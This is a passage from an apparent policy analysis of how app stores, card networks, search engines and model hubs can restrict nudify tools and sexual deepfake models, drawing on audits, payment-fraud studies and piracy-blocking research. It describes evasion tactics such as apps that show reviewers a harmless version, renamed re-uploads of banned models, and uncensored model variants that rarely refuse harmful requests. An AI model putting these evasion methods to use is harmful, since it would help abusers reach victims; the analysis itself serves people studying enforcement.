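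Two of the accounts had parental controls, which were supposed to limit the boy to apps suitable for his age and require a parent's approval. The Apple account with these controls still downloaded 24 of the apps and the Google one 51, and neither store ever asked for approval. Both stores largely let developers choose their own age ratings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Researchers' 13-Year-Old Test Accounts Downloaded 135 'Nudify' Apps* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report.

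The October test shows that a 13-year-old could easily find dozens of nudify apps. The increase from 64 apps to 135 doesn't show that the problem doubled in nine months, because the researchers used different accounts and search terms. The audits also can't show what share of nudify apps the stores reject, since outsiders only see the apps the stores accept.

### Why review missed them

TTP says the 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. That averages about 41 million downloads per app, so the list probably includes popular photo and video editors used mostly for ordinary purposes. A reviewer who tests such an app on an ordinary photo will see nothing wrong. Removing it would also affect millions of lawful users, which may be why Apple contacted some developers before removing their apps.

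Other developers hid what their apps did. In November WIRED described a network of more than 400 connected apps and websites, many of them disguised as tools such as language tutors and workout coaches. Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains* (2026) summarises how it worked. For example, a "pet portrait" app called Viefur, which sold 130 digital coins for about $4, contacted a server when a user installed it. The server determined whether the user saw the harmless version or a hidden tool for making sexual deepfakes. This seemed to depend partly on whether the user had come from the network's advertisements on Facebook or Instagram, so a reviewer who opened the app directly might see only the harmless version.

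The stores' identity checks didn't prevent this. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that researchers traced the network to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company, KeLing Technology Limited. A company name helps a victim begin a claim, but suing a small Hong Kong company from Ohio could cost more than the company owns. The name is more useful to the store, which can look for other apps with the same owner, bank account or server. However, an owner who expects this can register another company.

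Apple removed 19 of the network's apps after the investigation. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it had banned the operator in 2025. Apple and Google could have checked the operator's apps months earlier if Meta had shared what it knew with them at the time. Tuch recommends this kind of information sharing among gatekeepers who each see only part of a scheme.

Commissions may also give the stores less reason to look for nudify apps. The apps in the January audit had earned more than $117 million. At commission rates of 15% to 30%, Apple and Google together would have received between about $18 million and $35 million over the apps' lifetimes. Apple alone takes in more than $400 billion a year, so it probably didn't keep these apps for the money. The commissions more plausibly affect the stores' priorities. Stricter review costs money and delays honest developers, and a store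 loses nothing by missing a nudify app until somebody complains.

### Search as a control

The April audit suggests one easy improvement. A store could return no apps for searches containing words like "nudify", stop suggesting such words and refuse to sell advertisements against them. That would stop the store from leading people to these apps, but it wouldn't be enough on its own, because the October researchers found many of them with ordinary terms such as "AI video generator".

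A web search engine has to be more careful than an app store about blocking a word like "nudify", because the person searching may be a schoolboy looking for a tool, a parent who has just heard the word or a victim looking for help. Ranking the tools lower and advice for victims higher would serve the parent and the victim better than showing no results, and would still make the tools harder for the schoolboy to find.

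Google already makes the pictures themselves harder to find. It said in July 2024 that changes to its search engine had reduced exposure to explicit images by more than 70% in searches for fake nudes of named people. It also lowers the ranking of sites from which it has had to remove many such images. There seems to be no comparable figure for the tools that make the pictures. A tool may be harder to suppress, because a boy who has used one can send the address to his friends.

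### Ways around the store

The easiest way around an app store is a web browser. DeepSeek's website kept working in Italy and South Korea after its app was no longer available in app stores there. A nudifier can also stay available through a website, because its model runs on a server, and users lose little by switching from the app.

Bots in messaging services are another route. A user sends a photograph to an automated account and gets the altered picture back in the chat. In October 2024, WIRED counted at least 50 such bots on Telegram, with more than 4 million monthly users combined, though that total probably counts some people more than once. Apple and Google don't review individual bots. They could threaten to remove Telegram from their app stores, but removing it would affect hundreds of millions of people who use it for ordinary messaging. The messaging service is much better placed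 to close a bot's account.

People can also install apps from outside the official stores. Android phones have long allowed this, and the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology companies, requires Apple to allow it on iPhones in Europe. Apple still checks these apps for malware and fraud but doesn't apply its rules on sexual content. In February 2025 a pornography app became available to European iPhone users through an alternative store, over Apple's objections.

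Identity checks could also cover apps installed from outside the store. Google announced in 2025 that Android phones would require even these apps to come from verified developers, starting in a few countries in 2026. It later promised experienced users a way to install unverified apps. The requirement would make it harder for anonymous developers to reach ordinary phone users, but it would also affect people with good reasons for anonymity, such as the makers of a protest app in a dictatorship.

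### How well stores fit Kraakman's conditions

App stores don't meet Kraakman's condition of reliable prevention, because anyone willing to open a browser can bypass them. They come closer to meeting it for children and casual users, who often choose from the store's search results. A parent can also limit a child's phone to approved apps and websites, but this only helps if the store's age ratings are accurate.

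Kraakman's condition about the cost of detection is easier to meet. Suppose a store has 20,000 apps that edit pictures or video with AI, and a tester needs 20 minutes to try each one on an AI-generated photograph. Testing them all once would take about 6,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for four people. Testing them every three months would take about 15 people. Apple and Google could easily afford that, and TTP has shown that outsiders can do much of the work with a few test accounts.

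Apps that hide their purpose would take longer to test, because testers would have to reach them the way customers do, including through advertisements. Apple's new guideline should help with these apps, because hiding a feature from review now breaks the rules and reviewers no longer have to decide how harmful the feature is.

The law could also put more pressure on the stores. In May 2026 a coalition of 55 civil society groups asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google, according to EPIC (2026). The companies would probably rely on Section 230, but it didn't protect Apple's processing of payments in the case over casino-style games. A nudify app's sale of coins through the store's payment system looks similar, though a victim would still have to show that the store broke a law by processing the payment.

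Those payments also give a store a way to penalise developers who are otherwise out of reach. The store collects customers' money before it pays the developer, so it often holds several weeks of earnings. If an app earns $100,000 a month and the store keeps 30%, the store owes the developer about $70,000 for each month it holds. It could withhold that money while it investigates a serious complaint, and a court could order the store to pay some of the money to a victim, even if the developer's other assets were in a country where the victim could never collect.

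## Payment companies

A nudifier with its own website can collect payments without an app store, but it usually needs a bank. Most people pay online by card, and a seller can't accept cards without access to an account at a bank that belongs to a network such as Visa or Mastercard.

### How a network's rule reaches a website

Suppose a man types his card number into a nudifier's website to buy $10 of credits. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes how such a card payment works. The website sends the card number and the price to its bank, which sends a request through the card network to the customer's bank. The customer's bank can see the location of the website's bank and a code for the website's type of business. If the customer's bank approves the payment, it sends the money to the website's bank, usually within about a day, and the website's bank pays the website.

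Banks often leave the technical work to a payment processor. Some processors also sign up sellers themselves, so a small website may have no direct contact with the bank.

Visa's rules bind its member banks. If a bank's customer sells something the rules forbid, Visa can fine the bank, raise the fine if it happens again, and eventually stop the bank from serving merchants at all. A bank that earns a few thousand dollars a year from a website will usually drop the site rather than risk these penalties.

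The bank also risks its own money. Cardholders can dispute a charge many months later, and if the seller has disappeared by then, the bank has to cover the refund. Banks therefore charge risky businesses more. An ordinary shop might pay less than 2% of each sale, while a risky online business might pay 10% or more. Banks also commonly hold back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days. If a website takes $100,000 a month and its bank holds back 10% for 180 days, after six months the bank will have about $60,000 it can use to pay refunds and fines.

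Holding back revenue partly solves the problem of the judgment-proof seller, because it works much like the minimum asset requirement that Shavell considered. The bank can keep the money even if no court can reach the seller, just as an app store can keep a developer's unpaid earnings.

### Tracing spam to a few banks

The best evidence that banks are a chokepoint comes from research on email spam. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected almost a billion links from spam between August and October 2010 and had software visit the sites. They concentrated on sites that sold medicines, fake luxury goods or pirated software. These sites used about 69,000 domain names, but only 45 organisations or brands were behind them. Typically, an organisation supplied the online shop, handled the payments and paid spammers a commission for bringing in customers.

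One order shows how widely such a business can be spread. A network of hijacked computers sent an email advertising Viagra. The email linked to a site on a computer in Brazil, with a Russian domain name. The payment page was on a computer in Turkey, a bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and the goods came by post from Chennai in India. Police trying to stop this business would have needed help from several governments.

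The researchers attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards, and 76 of the payments went through. The card issuer told them which bank had received each payment. There were only 13 banks, and three of them handled payments for more than 95% of the goods, measured by how much spam advertised them.

The market for domain names was also concentrated, but a spammer who lost a name could replace it almost at once. The table compares the three things a spammer needed.

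| What the spammer needed | Share of the largest supplier | Cost of a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Almost 40% | Under $1 when bought in bulk |
| Web server | Just over 10% | As little as $30 a month, available on demand |
| Bank that accepts cards | Over 60% | Setup fees and a wait of days or weeks |

The researchers couldn't find anyone who would provide a working merchant account in less than five days. They kept buying for another four months. Many of the sellers changed banks in that time, but the researchers found only one bank they hadn't already seen.

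The researchers did not buy from every site. They assumed that sites belonging to the same organisation used the same bank, and their repeat purchases almost always supported this. They also left out pornography, which is a bigger problem for applying the results to AI. The operator of a nudifier can present it as an ordinary adult site or a photo editor, and so may have more banks to choose from than a seller of fake Viagra.

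Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks refuse their customers' card payments to the banks that served spammers, at least for the types of goods the spammers sold. Investigators could keep the list of banks current with a modest number of test purchases, and would probably find a seller's new bank faster than the seller could switch to another. American card issuers had already blocked some payments to gambling sites in a similar way.

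### What happened when brand owners complained

Visa and the owners of well-known brands soon took more targeted action. In 2011 Visa classified online pharmacies as high-risk and increased its fines. Brand owners could buy a counterfeit from a website and report it to the card network, which would identify the seller's bank and tell it to act.

McCoy and colleagues tracked 25 organisations that sold medicines and 15 that sold pirated software. They placed 429 successful orders over two years and obtained details of about 170 complaints. Nearly every account that received a complaint went out of use within 30 days.

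The researchers then checked what happened the next time they tried to buy from the same seller. For comparison, they did the same for accounts that had gone out of use without a complaint.

| Result of the next purchase | Medicines, no complaint (141 accounts) | Medicines, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment went to the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
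| Payment went to a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

After a complaint, the seller usually lost its bank as well as its account. But most sellers of medicines found another bank, and they were no more likely to stop selling than those whose accounts closed without a complaint. Complaints seem to have hurt software sellers much more. Some of that difference could be chance, since there were only 16 accounts, but the sellers' own messages support the finding. In late November 2011 one organisation announced that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a participant in a Russian-language forum soon wrote that all the others had closed too.

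McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked because one large manufacturer complained about every seller and then about each new account the sellers opened. Complaints about medicines were less thorough but still annoyed the people involved, one of whom wrote that "Visa is burning us with napalm".

A simple calculation shows why the manufacturer's persistence mattered. Suppose a seller makes $40,000 profit on $100,000 of monthly sales. If its bank closes the account after a month and keeps the 10% of sales it had held back, the profit falls to $30,000. If the seller then needs two weeks to find another bank, it has averaged $20,000 a month over the six weeks and would probably carry on. If the search takes two months because every bank has heard about the seller, the average falls to $10,000 a month, and if no bank will take the seller, it has no card sales.

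### How sellers adapted

Some sellers tried to identify investigators by phoning first-time customers or asking for a photograph of an identity document. These checks also drove away real customers. After one pharmacy business introduced such a check, a person who advertised for it complained that only about 10% of their orders were being completed.

Others took advantage of the rule that only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of it. Two software sellers removed the complaining manufacturer's programs from their sites, went on selling other companies' programs, and kept using the same banks.

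Sellers also disguised their business. When the study began in 2010, about 10% of the payments for medicines carried the wrong business code. By its last two months the figure was close to 70%, with some pharmacies appearing as grocery stores. One software seller took payments through the account of a car rental agency in Spain. Such deception is risky, because a bank that discovers it can close the account without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

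Some sellers who lost their card accounts tried PayPal, Western Union or Bitcoin. None of these seems to have worked well at the time, because customers could easily find another shop that took cards.

Payment controls have also worked against a service that sells no physical goods. In *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, Park (2016) studied businesses that knock other people's websites offline for a fee. Park found that undermining their payment system could limit their activities and made accepting payments riskier for them.

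A nudifier has a similar business, and investigating one would be cheap. A tester could buy a few credits, upload an AI-generated picture of a woman, and send the result and the payment record to the card network.

It is harder to say who would keep doing this. A software company loses sales to pirates and can pay staff to pursue them for months. A schoolgirl whose classmate has made a fake nude of her can't do that, and may not know which site he used, so a regulator or campaign group would have to do it instead. The card networks would also need to accept complaints from people who aren't in the pictures. Otherwise, a nudifier could copy the sellers of pirated software by blocking photographs of the few women who had complained.

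### How Civitai lost its card payments

Payment companies have already pressured AI image sites. Civitai sells memberships and a currency called Buzz, which users spend to make images. Civitai (2025) reported in October that payment processors had told it in January 2025 to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments.

Civitai first tried to satisfy the payment companies with narrower restrictions. That spring it banned material about incest, self-harm and several fetishes, as well as pictures of people under hypnosis or with guns pointed at them, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also made content showing real people harder to find and stopped creators from earning money from it.

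Civitai still lost its card processor. On 20 May it announced that card payments would stop on 23 May, and encouraged users to buy Buzz in bulk or a year's membership before then. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) explained that some payment companies treat AI image sites that allow sexual material as high-risk, even if the material is lawful and moderated. The processor, which Civitai didn't name, withdrew on 22 May, a day early.

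On the same day, Civitai banned all models and images of real people, including harmless images such as fan art of Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) described the ban as a requirement for continuing its talks with specialist payment companies. Civitai was therefore trying to win over a new processor, since it already knew it was losing the old one.

The ban affected images that no payment company could have seen. Civitai had always prohibited users from making sexual images of people without their consent, but it let users download the models. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) describes how people would download one model of a woman's face and another of a sexual act, then combine them on their own computers or a cloud service. After the ban, a prolific maker of such images complained on Telegram of being affected by the loss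 of the models. Volunteers had started saving copies when the pressure on Civitai became public, but one said that thousands of models were already impossible to back up. Some models later appeared on Hugging Face.

Civitai went without card payments for months and turned to cryptocurrency and gift cards. The number of people buying Buzz fell by 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. The loss of card payments probably explains most of this drop, but some regular customers had stocked up in May, and others may have left because of the new rules. At the end of July, Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, also banned the use of its models for sexually explicit images. Civitai announced in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that its image generator would no longer offer Stability AI's core models.

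In October 2025 Civitai split its business in two, with a separate site called Civitai Green that excludes sexual content and takes cards through Stripe. The original site kept sexual content and went on without ordinary card payments. Users there could no longer make sexual images with the free Buzz credits they earned by taking part in the site, and had to use another kind, which they could buy or earn from other users. Civitai said this would help keep out people who used free credits to test harmful requests against its filters. It also announced plans to let anyone run their own version of Civitai, so that no payment processor or government could shut down the whole service.

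The payment companies therefore got a complete ban on models of real people but not the removal of sexual content they had first demanded. Civitai probably made this choice for financial reasons. It had already stopped paying creators for content showing real people, so it had less to lose by banning it. If it had removed all sexual images from the original site, it might have lost more customers than it did when it lost card payments.

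### Tensor.Art follows

After Civitai's ban, many creators moved their models to a similar site, Tensor.Art, which had a tool for importing them directly. In July 2025 Tensor.Art announced it was "temporarily" restricting sexual content and models of celebrities, and switching off the import tool. It blamed "mandatory requirements from credit card organizations and regulatory authorities" but didn't name any of them, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025).

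The software manufacturer's campaign had worked in much the same way. If Civitai alone had come under pressure, the creators who used it could have moved their models to Tensor.Art with a few clicks. The manufacturer had a deliberate plan, but there is no sign that the payment companies did. Some of them had profited from this kind of material before the pressure began. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reported that Stripe processed payments for sites that produced sexual AI images of people without their consent, although it refused to serve the adult industry.

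### What the law required and what the processors required

When Civitai banned content depicting real people, it mentioned the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week, and the EU's AI Act. Neither law required the ban at the time. The Take It Down Act doesn't cover models, and the EU added its ban on nudification systems later. Neither law prohibited a model that makes ordinary pictures of a real person, such as Harrison Ford in a hat.

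The deadline came from the payment companies. Civitai said it had to finish removing the models that week to prepare for a new processor's service. The new laws may still have played a part, because a processor might reasonably avoid a customer that looks likely to get into legal trouble. Tensor.Art blamed both card companies and regulators, so we can't tell how much each contributed there.

The processors' January demand was also about whether an image was sexual at all, rather than whether the person in it had consented to its publication, which is the test in the Take It Down Act. Civitai could have met the demand by deleting every drawing of an invented adult while keeping thousands of models that showed real women fully clothed. People would have continued to download those models and combine them with sexual ones from other sites.

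Only the later demand, about real people, addressed the main harm, but a payment company could make that demand much more easily than it could check compliance. Maiberg notes that automated systems can't recognise a model of someone who isn't well known, and a processor has even less chance of finding one than Civitai does. At most, it can ask Civitai how it enforces the rule and threaten to stop serving it if the answer is inadequate.

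### Letters from 47 attorneys general

In August 2025, 47 US state and territory attorneys general wrote to major payment platforms and search engines about sexual deepfakes, asking the payment companies to do more. The attorneys general's national association dates the letters 22 August (NAAG, 2025), and several of the states announced them on 26 August.

The attorneys general asked payment companies to refuse service to sellers found to be connected to deepfake pornography or the tools for making it, and to remove those sellers from their networks. They also asked search engines to treat searches for "undress apps" or "how to make deepfake pornography" like searches for how to build a bomb, by showing warnings and directing people elsewhere, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Urges Tech Companies To Stop The Spread* (2025).

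The letters were nonbinding requests. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta to Companies* (2025) says they were meant to open communication, learn what the companies were already doing and ask them to commit to more. The letters cited no new legal duty for payment companies, and the states don't appear to have published replies or results.

More than a year later, nudify tools were still easy to pay for. The Tech Transparency Project's October 2026 audit found dozens of them in the app stores, where Apple and Google collect the money. This shows that a nudifier can charge customers' cards through a much larger company. Visa is very unlikely to threaten to cut off Apple's card payments over a few dozen apps, so it would have to rely on Apple to remove them. The letters may still have had some effect, since payment companies may have quietly dropped some websites.

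It might have been more useful to ask each payment company to report how many nudifiers it had dropped, how it had found them, and how many had returned under another name. Outsiders could then have compared the company's claims with their own test purchases, as McCoy and colleagues did with pharmacies.

### When there is nothing to pay for

Payment companies can enforce rules only when somebody is selling something. If a hobbyist uploads an uncensored model to Hugging Face and another person downloads it and runs it at home, neither makes a payment that Visa could refuse. The same is true of a free Hugging Face Space that undresses people in photographs.

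A payment company can still threaten the hub's own income, as the processors did with Civitai. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* notes that Mastercard, Visa, PayPal, Stripe and a few others process most of the money people earn online, and some of them have used that position against sexual games as well. How much the threat matters depends on how the hub earns its money. Civitai relied on small purchases from thousands of individuals, which are hard to collect without cards. Hugging Face probably earns much of its revenue from companies, which can pay by bank transfer. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, it could easily keep the hub open without card payments.

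The threat is also crude, because a processor can only cut off the whole hub or leave it alone. It can't refuse payment for a single model, because none of the hub's three million models has a price. If Hugging Face did depend on card payments, it might respond to the threat by removing every model with "uncensored" in its name, including those that security researchers use.

Paying uploaders gives a hub more precise control over each one. Civitai lets creators turn the Buzz they earn into money, so it can stop one creator's earnings without closing the account. Payouts can also help identify creators, but only those who take money. A creator known to the public only by a username may have given the payout company a real name and a bank account, and a court could order that company to reveal them.

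## Where models go after a route is closed

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, while it was trying to secure a new card processor. Some of its users were already saving copies. Volunteers organised on the chat service Discord and uploaded the models to Hugging Face, some using a program that transferred files in batches. In July, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the banned models there.

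The uploaders gave the models on Hugging Face titles such as "LORA" or "Test model" and left out the names of the people they imitated, so a search for an actress's name would not have found them. The reporter found them with a list from Wagner and Cetinic (2025), two University of Zurich researchers who had studied Civitai for *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*. The list gave the name, old address and hash (a fingerprint of the file) of at least 50,000 deleted models. The uploaders had apparently changed the labels but not the files, so Hugging Face could have used the same list to find the models.

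About one in ten of the deleted models had reappeared on Hugging Face within roughly two months. These could account for much more than a tenth of the deleted models' use, because volunteers probably saved the most popular ones first.

Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions. Its content policy doesn't expressly ban models that imitate real people, and two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin. More than a week later, Transformer found that the re-uploaded models were still up. It also found a model for making sexual images of a teenage-looking version of an actress, which had been on the site for almost five months. That model was uploaded before Civitai's ban, so it wasn't a response to the ban.

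Hugging Face told Transformer that its team was always looking for content that broke its rules, and asked people to report it. After Transformer sent a list of addresses, Hugging Face removed some of the models by 24 July but didn't ban the most prolific uploaders. Transformer's June 2026 follow-up, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, reported that the model of the actress was gone. Most of the uploaders still had accounts, but some or all of their files were gone, and another user was offering more than a dozen tools for making fake nudes of political figures.

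### Copies on other hubs

A broader study suggests that copying between hubs is routine. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight hubs and identified 23,947 image models with descriptions advertising something that at least one large hub prohibits or restricts. About 41% of these models were copies that one hub had taken from another. Most of the full set were for sexual images, many were for copyrighted characters, and only 935 were for imitating real people.

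The largest jump came on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules on several kinds of sexual content, when hundreds of its models appeared on a site that archives models from other hubs. This looks more like a precautionary backup than the migration Wang and colleagues call it, because the number of new models of this kind on Civitai hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. By May 2026, the archive listed 8,318 of the models in the study, including 997 that Civitai had removed but that people could still get through the archive.

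Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archived files to 942 collections on Hugging Face, which belonged to only 424 accounts. About 80% of the collections had no description or an empty one, so software that reads descriptions would have had nothing to check.

A reviewer could look through 424 accounts in a few weeks, but deleting whole collections would be crude. Two collections contained the same 9,982 files, and the researchers had identified 365 of them (less than 4%) as harmful. If Hugging Face had deleted only one of these collections, every file would have remained available in the other.

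### How much use a closure prevents

Displacement, the movement of users or files to another route, reduces the benefit of closing a route but doesn't always eliminate it. Suppose a route carries a share s of all use, and a fraction r of its users move elsewhere when it closes. If they use the new route as much as the old one and nobody else changes their behaviour, closing the route cuts total use by

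s(1 − r).

Suppose 80 of every 100 people who make fake nudes get their models from one hub. If the hub bans the models and 60% of those people find another source, 48 people move and 32 stop, so use falls by 80% × (1 − 60%) = 32%. If only 20 of the 100 used the hub, the same ban would cut use by 8%.

People who move may also make fewer images, for example because the new source is slower or has fewer models. If they make half as many as before, the cut in the first example rises from 32% to 56%.

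Nobody has measured s and r for Civitai's ban. The closest study concerns Mr.DeepFakes, a large deepfake pornography site that closed on 5 May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) followed weekly activity on 4chan and two unnamed pornography sites. To estimate what would have happened without the two events, they used other pornographic sections of the same sites, weighted to match the earlier trend in the deepfake section.

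Activity rose on all three sites. The deepfake section of the first unnamed site averaged 737 more posts a week than the estimate, and a section for AI-made images on the second averaged 103 more. A 4chan board where people request sexual images averaged about 3,294 more, and 86% of the opening posts sampled there asked for fakes of real people.

Some of this increase looks like displacement, but not all of it can be. Mr.DeepFakes had about 49,000 posts over roughly seven years, an average of around 134 a week. Even if it was several times busier by the end, its users could hardly account for the whole increase. Activity on the first site had also begun to rise in March, before either event, and 4chan had been offline for part of April. Demand for fakes was probably growing anyway, and publicity about the closure may have added to it.

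Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro can't separate the effect of the closure from that of the new law. They also stopped collecting data in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to start removing images within 48 hours. Their results show that closing one site may do little while others stay open, but don't measure the effect of the 48-hour requirement.

### Blocking one piracy site or many

Researchers studying film piracy can compare weak and strong versions of the same measure. British courts ordered the country's main internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more sites in 2013 and another 52 in 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2018) examines all three rounds using records from a company that tracks a panel of internet users.

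They grouped people by how often they had visited the blocked sites beforehand. If a block changes behaviour, it should have the largest effect on frequent visitors and almost none on people who had never visited. They had totals for ten groups of users for the first two rounds, and records for 28,314 individuals for the third. The table gives the results for people who had used the blocked sites.

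| | The Pirate Bay, 2012 | 19 sites, 2013 | 52 sites, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to the blocked sites | Down almost 90% | Down 83% | Down 90% |
| Total piracy | Slightly lower | Much lower | Much lower |
| Visits to paid legal streaming | No detectable change | Up 11% | Up 10% |

The first row shows similar results for all three rounds, but people responded to them differently. In 2012 they moved to other piracy sites or used virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country. When many sites disappeared at once, finding a reliable replacement took more effort, and some people turned to services such as Netflix. In the journal version, Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) count 53 sites in the last round and report a 7% to 12% increase in legal subscription use. They also found evidence that the effort of finding and learning to use new sites explains the difference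 between rounds.

In the formula, blocking more sites raises s, because the measure covers more of the use, and lowers r, because fewer easy alternatives remain.

The film industry's trade association gave unrestricted funding to the research programme behind these studies, though the researchers say they worked without its oversight. The researchers followed people for only three months after each round of blocking, and Danaher accepted that some users may eventually relapse, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*. A different study, reported in TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds*, found that some households gave up piracy but others learned to get around the blocks, and that legal services gained nothing.

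Results from other countries are also mixed. Blocks in India increased legal viewing by 8.1% in 2019 and 3.1% in 2020, and blocks in Brazil increased it by 5.2% in 2021, according to Complete Music Update's *New study says web-blocking drives people from piracy to legit sites* (2024). In 2015, Brazilian police shut down the country's most popular piracy site. *From Bootleg to Binge* found that the site's users then made 20% more visits to other piracy streaming sites and 6% more to Netflix. Closing a dominant site can therefore move some use to legal services, even if much of it moves to other piracy sites.

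### What carries over to models

Piracy blocking is a better guide to how blocking would affect nudifier sites than to how it would affect downloads of model weights. People who watch pirated films or use nudifier sites need a working site each time, so blocks repeatedly inconvenience them, while someone who wants a model needs to find it only once.

Film fans can also switch to a cheap legal service. Someone who wants sexual images of a colleague has no lawful substitute, so they have to find another tool or give up. Many people who want an uncensored model for fiction or security research have lawful alternatives, so losing one download page may hardly matter to them.

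In the individual records from 2014, only the lightest users of piracy sites watched more legal video after the blocks. They were 89% of the people in the analysis but made only about 36% of the visits to piracy sites, based on the averages Danaher and colleagues give for each group. The heaviest users were 6% of the people and made about 60% of the visits. If a small share of users similarly makes most fake nudes, a closure could discourage most users and still prevent well under half of the images.

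It would still protect many people. A schoolboy who makes one picture of one classmate counts as a light user, but the harm to that classmate can be severe.

### When one copy is enough

The formula is much less useful when a single copy can cause a catastrophe. Suppose ten hosts each have a copy of a dangerous model, and each has a 95% chance of finding and removing it, independently of the others. The chance that all ten copies go is

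0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

There is therefore a 40% chance that at least one remains. The next table shows how this changes with the number of hosts.

| Hosts with a copy | Average share of copies removed | Chance that no copy remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 60% |
| 50 | 95% | 8% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.6% |

The hosts are equally reliable in every row. If the file makes fake nudes, removing 95% of the copies could greatly reduce its use, at least among people who won't search for long. The last column matters more if the file helps someone carry out a serious attack. A 99% chance of removing all ten copies would require each host to be about 99.9% reliable.

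Hosts that share a list of banned files would not act independently. If the list has a 95% chance of including the file, and every host deletes whatever is on it, the chance that all ten copies are deleted is 95% instead of 60%. But someone who changes the file slightly can then avoid detection by all ten hosts. The calculation also leaves out copies on people's own computers, which no host can remove.

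Even if every copy of a modified model disappeared, somebody could often remake it quickly from the original. When the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Sometimes users don't have to leave the hub. Hugging Face removed the hacking version of GLM-5.3 but left up another version. According to Stokel-Walker, the same uploader claimed that this other version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. The removal probably made almost no difference to someone planning an attack.

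### What makes moving costly

Small obstacles can still greatly reduce harm done at scale. *Video Deepfake Abuse* compares two image generators from 2022. OpenAI offered DALL-E 2 only through its own service, which filtered requests and pictures. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion with a filter that users could easily switch off. Researchers found ways around some of DALL-E 2's safeguards, but the paper found no evidence that anyone had successfully used it at scale to make fake nudes of particular people. Versions of Stable Diffusion became common tools for making them.

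When people have to leave a large hub, they first lose an easy way to find models. The generic titles on Hugging Face hid the banned models from its staff, but also from anyone who didn't already know where to look. Other uploaders replace letters in sensitive words with symbols or numbers, and Wang and colleagues found 66 models with such names. These names can get past a word filter, but they also make the models harder to find with an ordinary search.

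Some makers help users find a model after a ban by linking to copies elsewhere. About 9% of the models in the study had descriptions that linked to a copy on another hub. A hub that bans a model could also delete links to it from the uploader's other pages, which would be easier than finding the copies.

A saved copy also stops improving. About 95% of the models in the study were LoRAs, which work only with a suitable general model. When a better general model comes out, users want new versions, and makers with an audience are more likely to supply them. One network of 668 models advertised a service that made models to order and had completed 914 commissions. Such a business needs strangers to find it, so moving harms it more than it harms a volunteer who only wants to preserve old files.

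A model that loses its description can still produce pictures that are almost as harmful. Many makers use the description to list special words that users should include in a request to get the best results. When Wang and colleagues tested a sample of models on the kind of harm each one advertised, the pictures scored 3.49 out of 5 for harmfulness with these words and 3.42 without them.

Hubs also store models for free and pay for downloads. If sending a gigabyte costs 2 cents, sending a 150-megabyte LoRA to 10,000 people would cost about $30, which a hobbyist could afford. Sending a 140-gigabyte language model to the same number of people would cost $28,000. Losing free hosting is therefore a much bigger problem for people who distribute large language models than for those who distribute LoRAs of celebrities.

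Users without a powerful computer also need somewhere to run the model. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the models on two commercial services that run models for other people's software. Those companies could refuse to offer a model that a hub has banned, but only if the hub tells them about the ban.

Finally, users have to trust the file. A model from an unknown site might contain malicious code or be mislabeled. Large hubs reassure users by scanning files and showing comments and download counts. A published hash partly replaces these assurances, because anyone can use it to check that a copy matches the original. Hubs can also use hashes to find banned models, but a hub that shares its list of banned hashes should give it to other companies privately, because a public list would help users verify copies of those models.

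### Hubs abroad and file-sharing networks

China blocks Hugging Face and has large hubs of its own. An American or European regulator may have no practical way to make a Chinese hub delete a model, though it could ask internet providers at home to block the site.

A foreign hub may have strict rules of its own. One large Chinese hub restricts 16 of the 17 kinds of material in Wang and colleagues' study, about twice as many as Hugging Face. Even so, the researchers found 1,708 of the models they were searching for there, compared with 621 on Hugging Face. Their search relied on descriptions, so it would have missed many of the unlabelled files on Hugging Face, and the counts are weak evidence of which hub enforces its rules better.

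Chinese hubs can act quickly on subjects that matter to their government, and some makers of image models seem to rely on this. Four developers added 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases to the descriptions of 12 models unrelated to politics, describing the phrases as protection against theft. If someone copied a model and its description to a strictly moderated site, the site's automatic filters might remove the copy. Those filters could presumably screen for sexual models of real people too, if the authorities or the companies cared as much about them.

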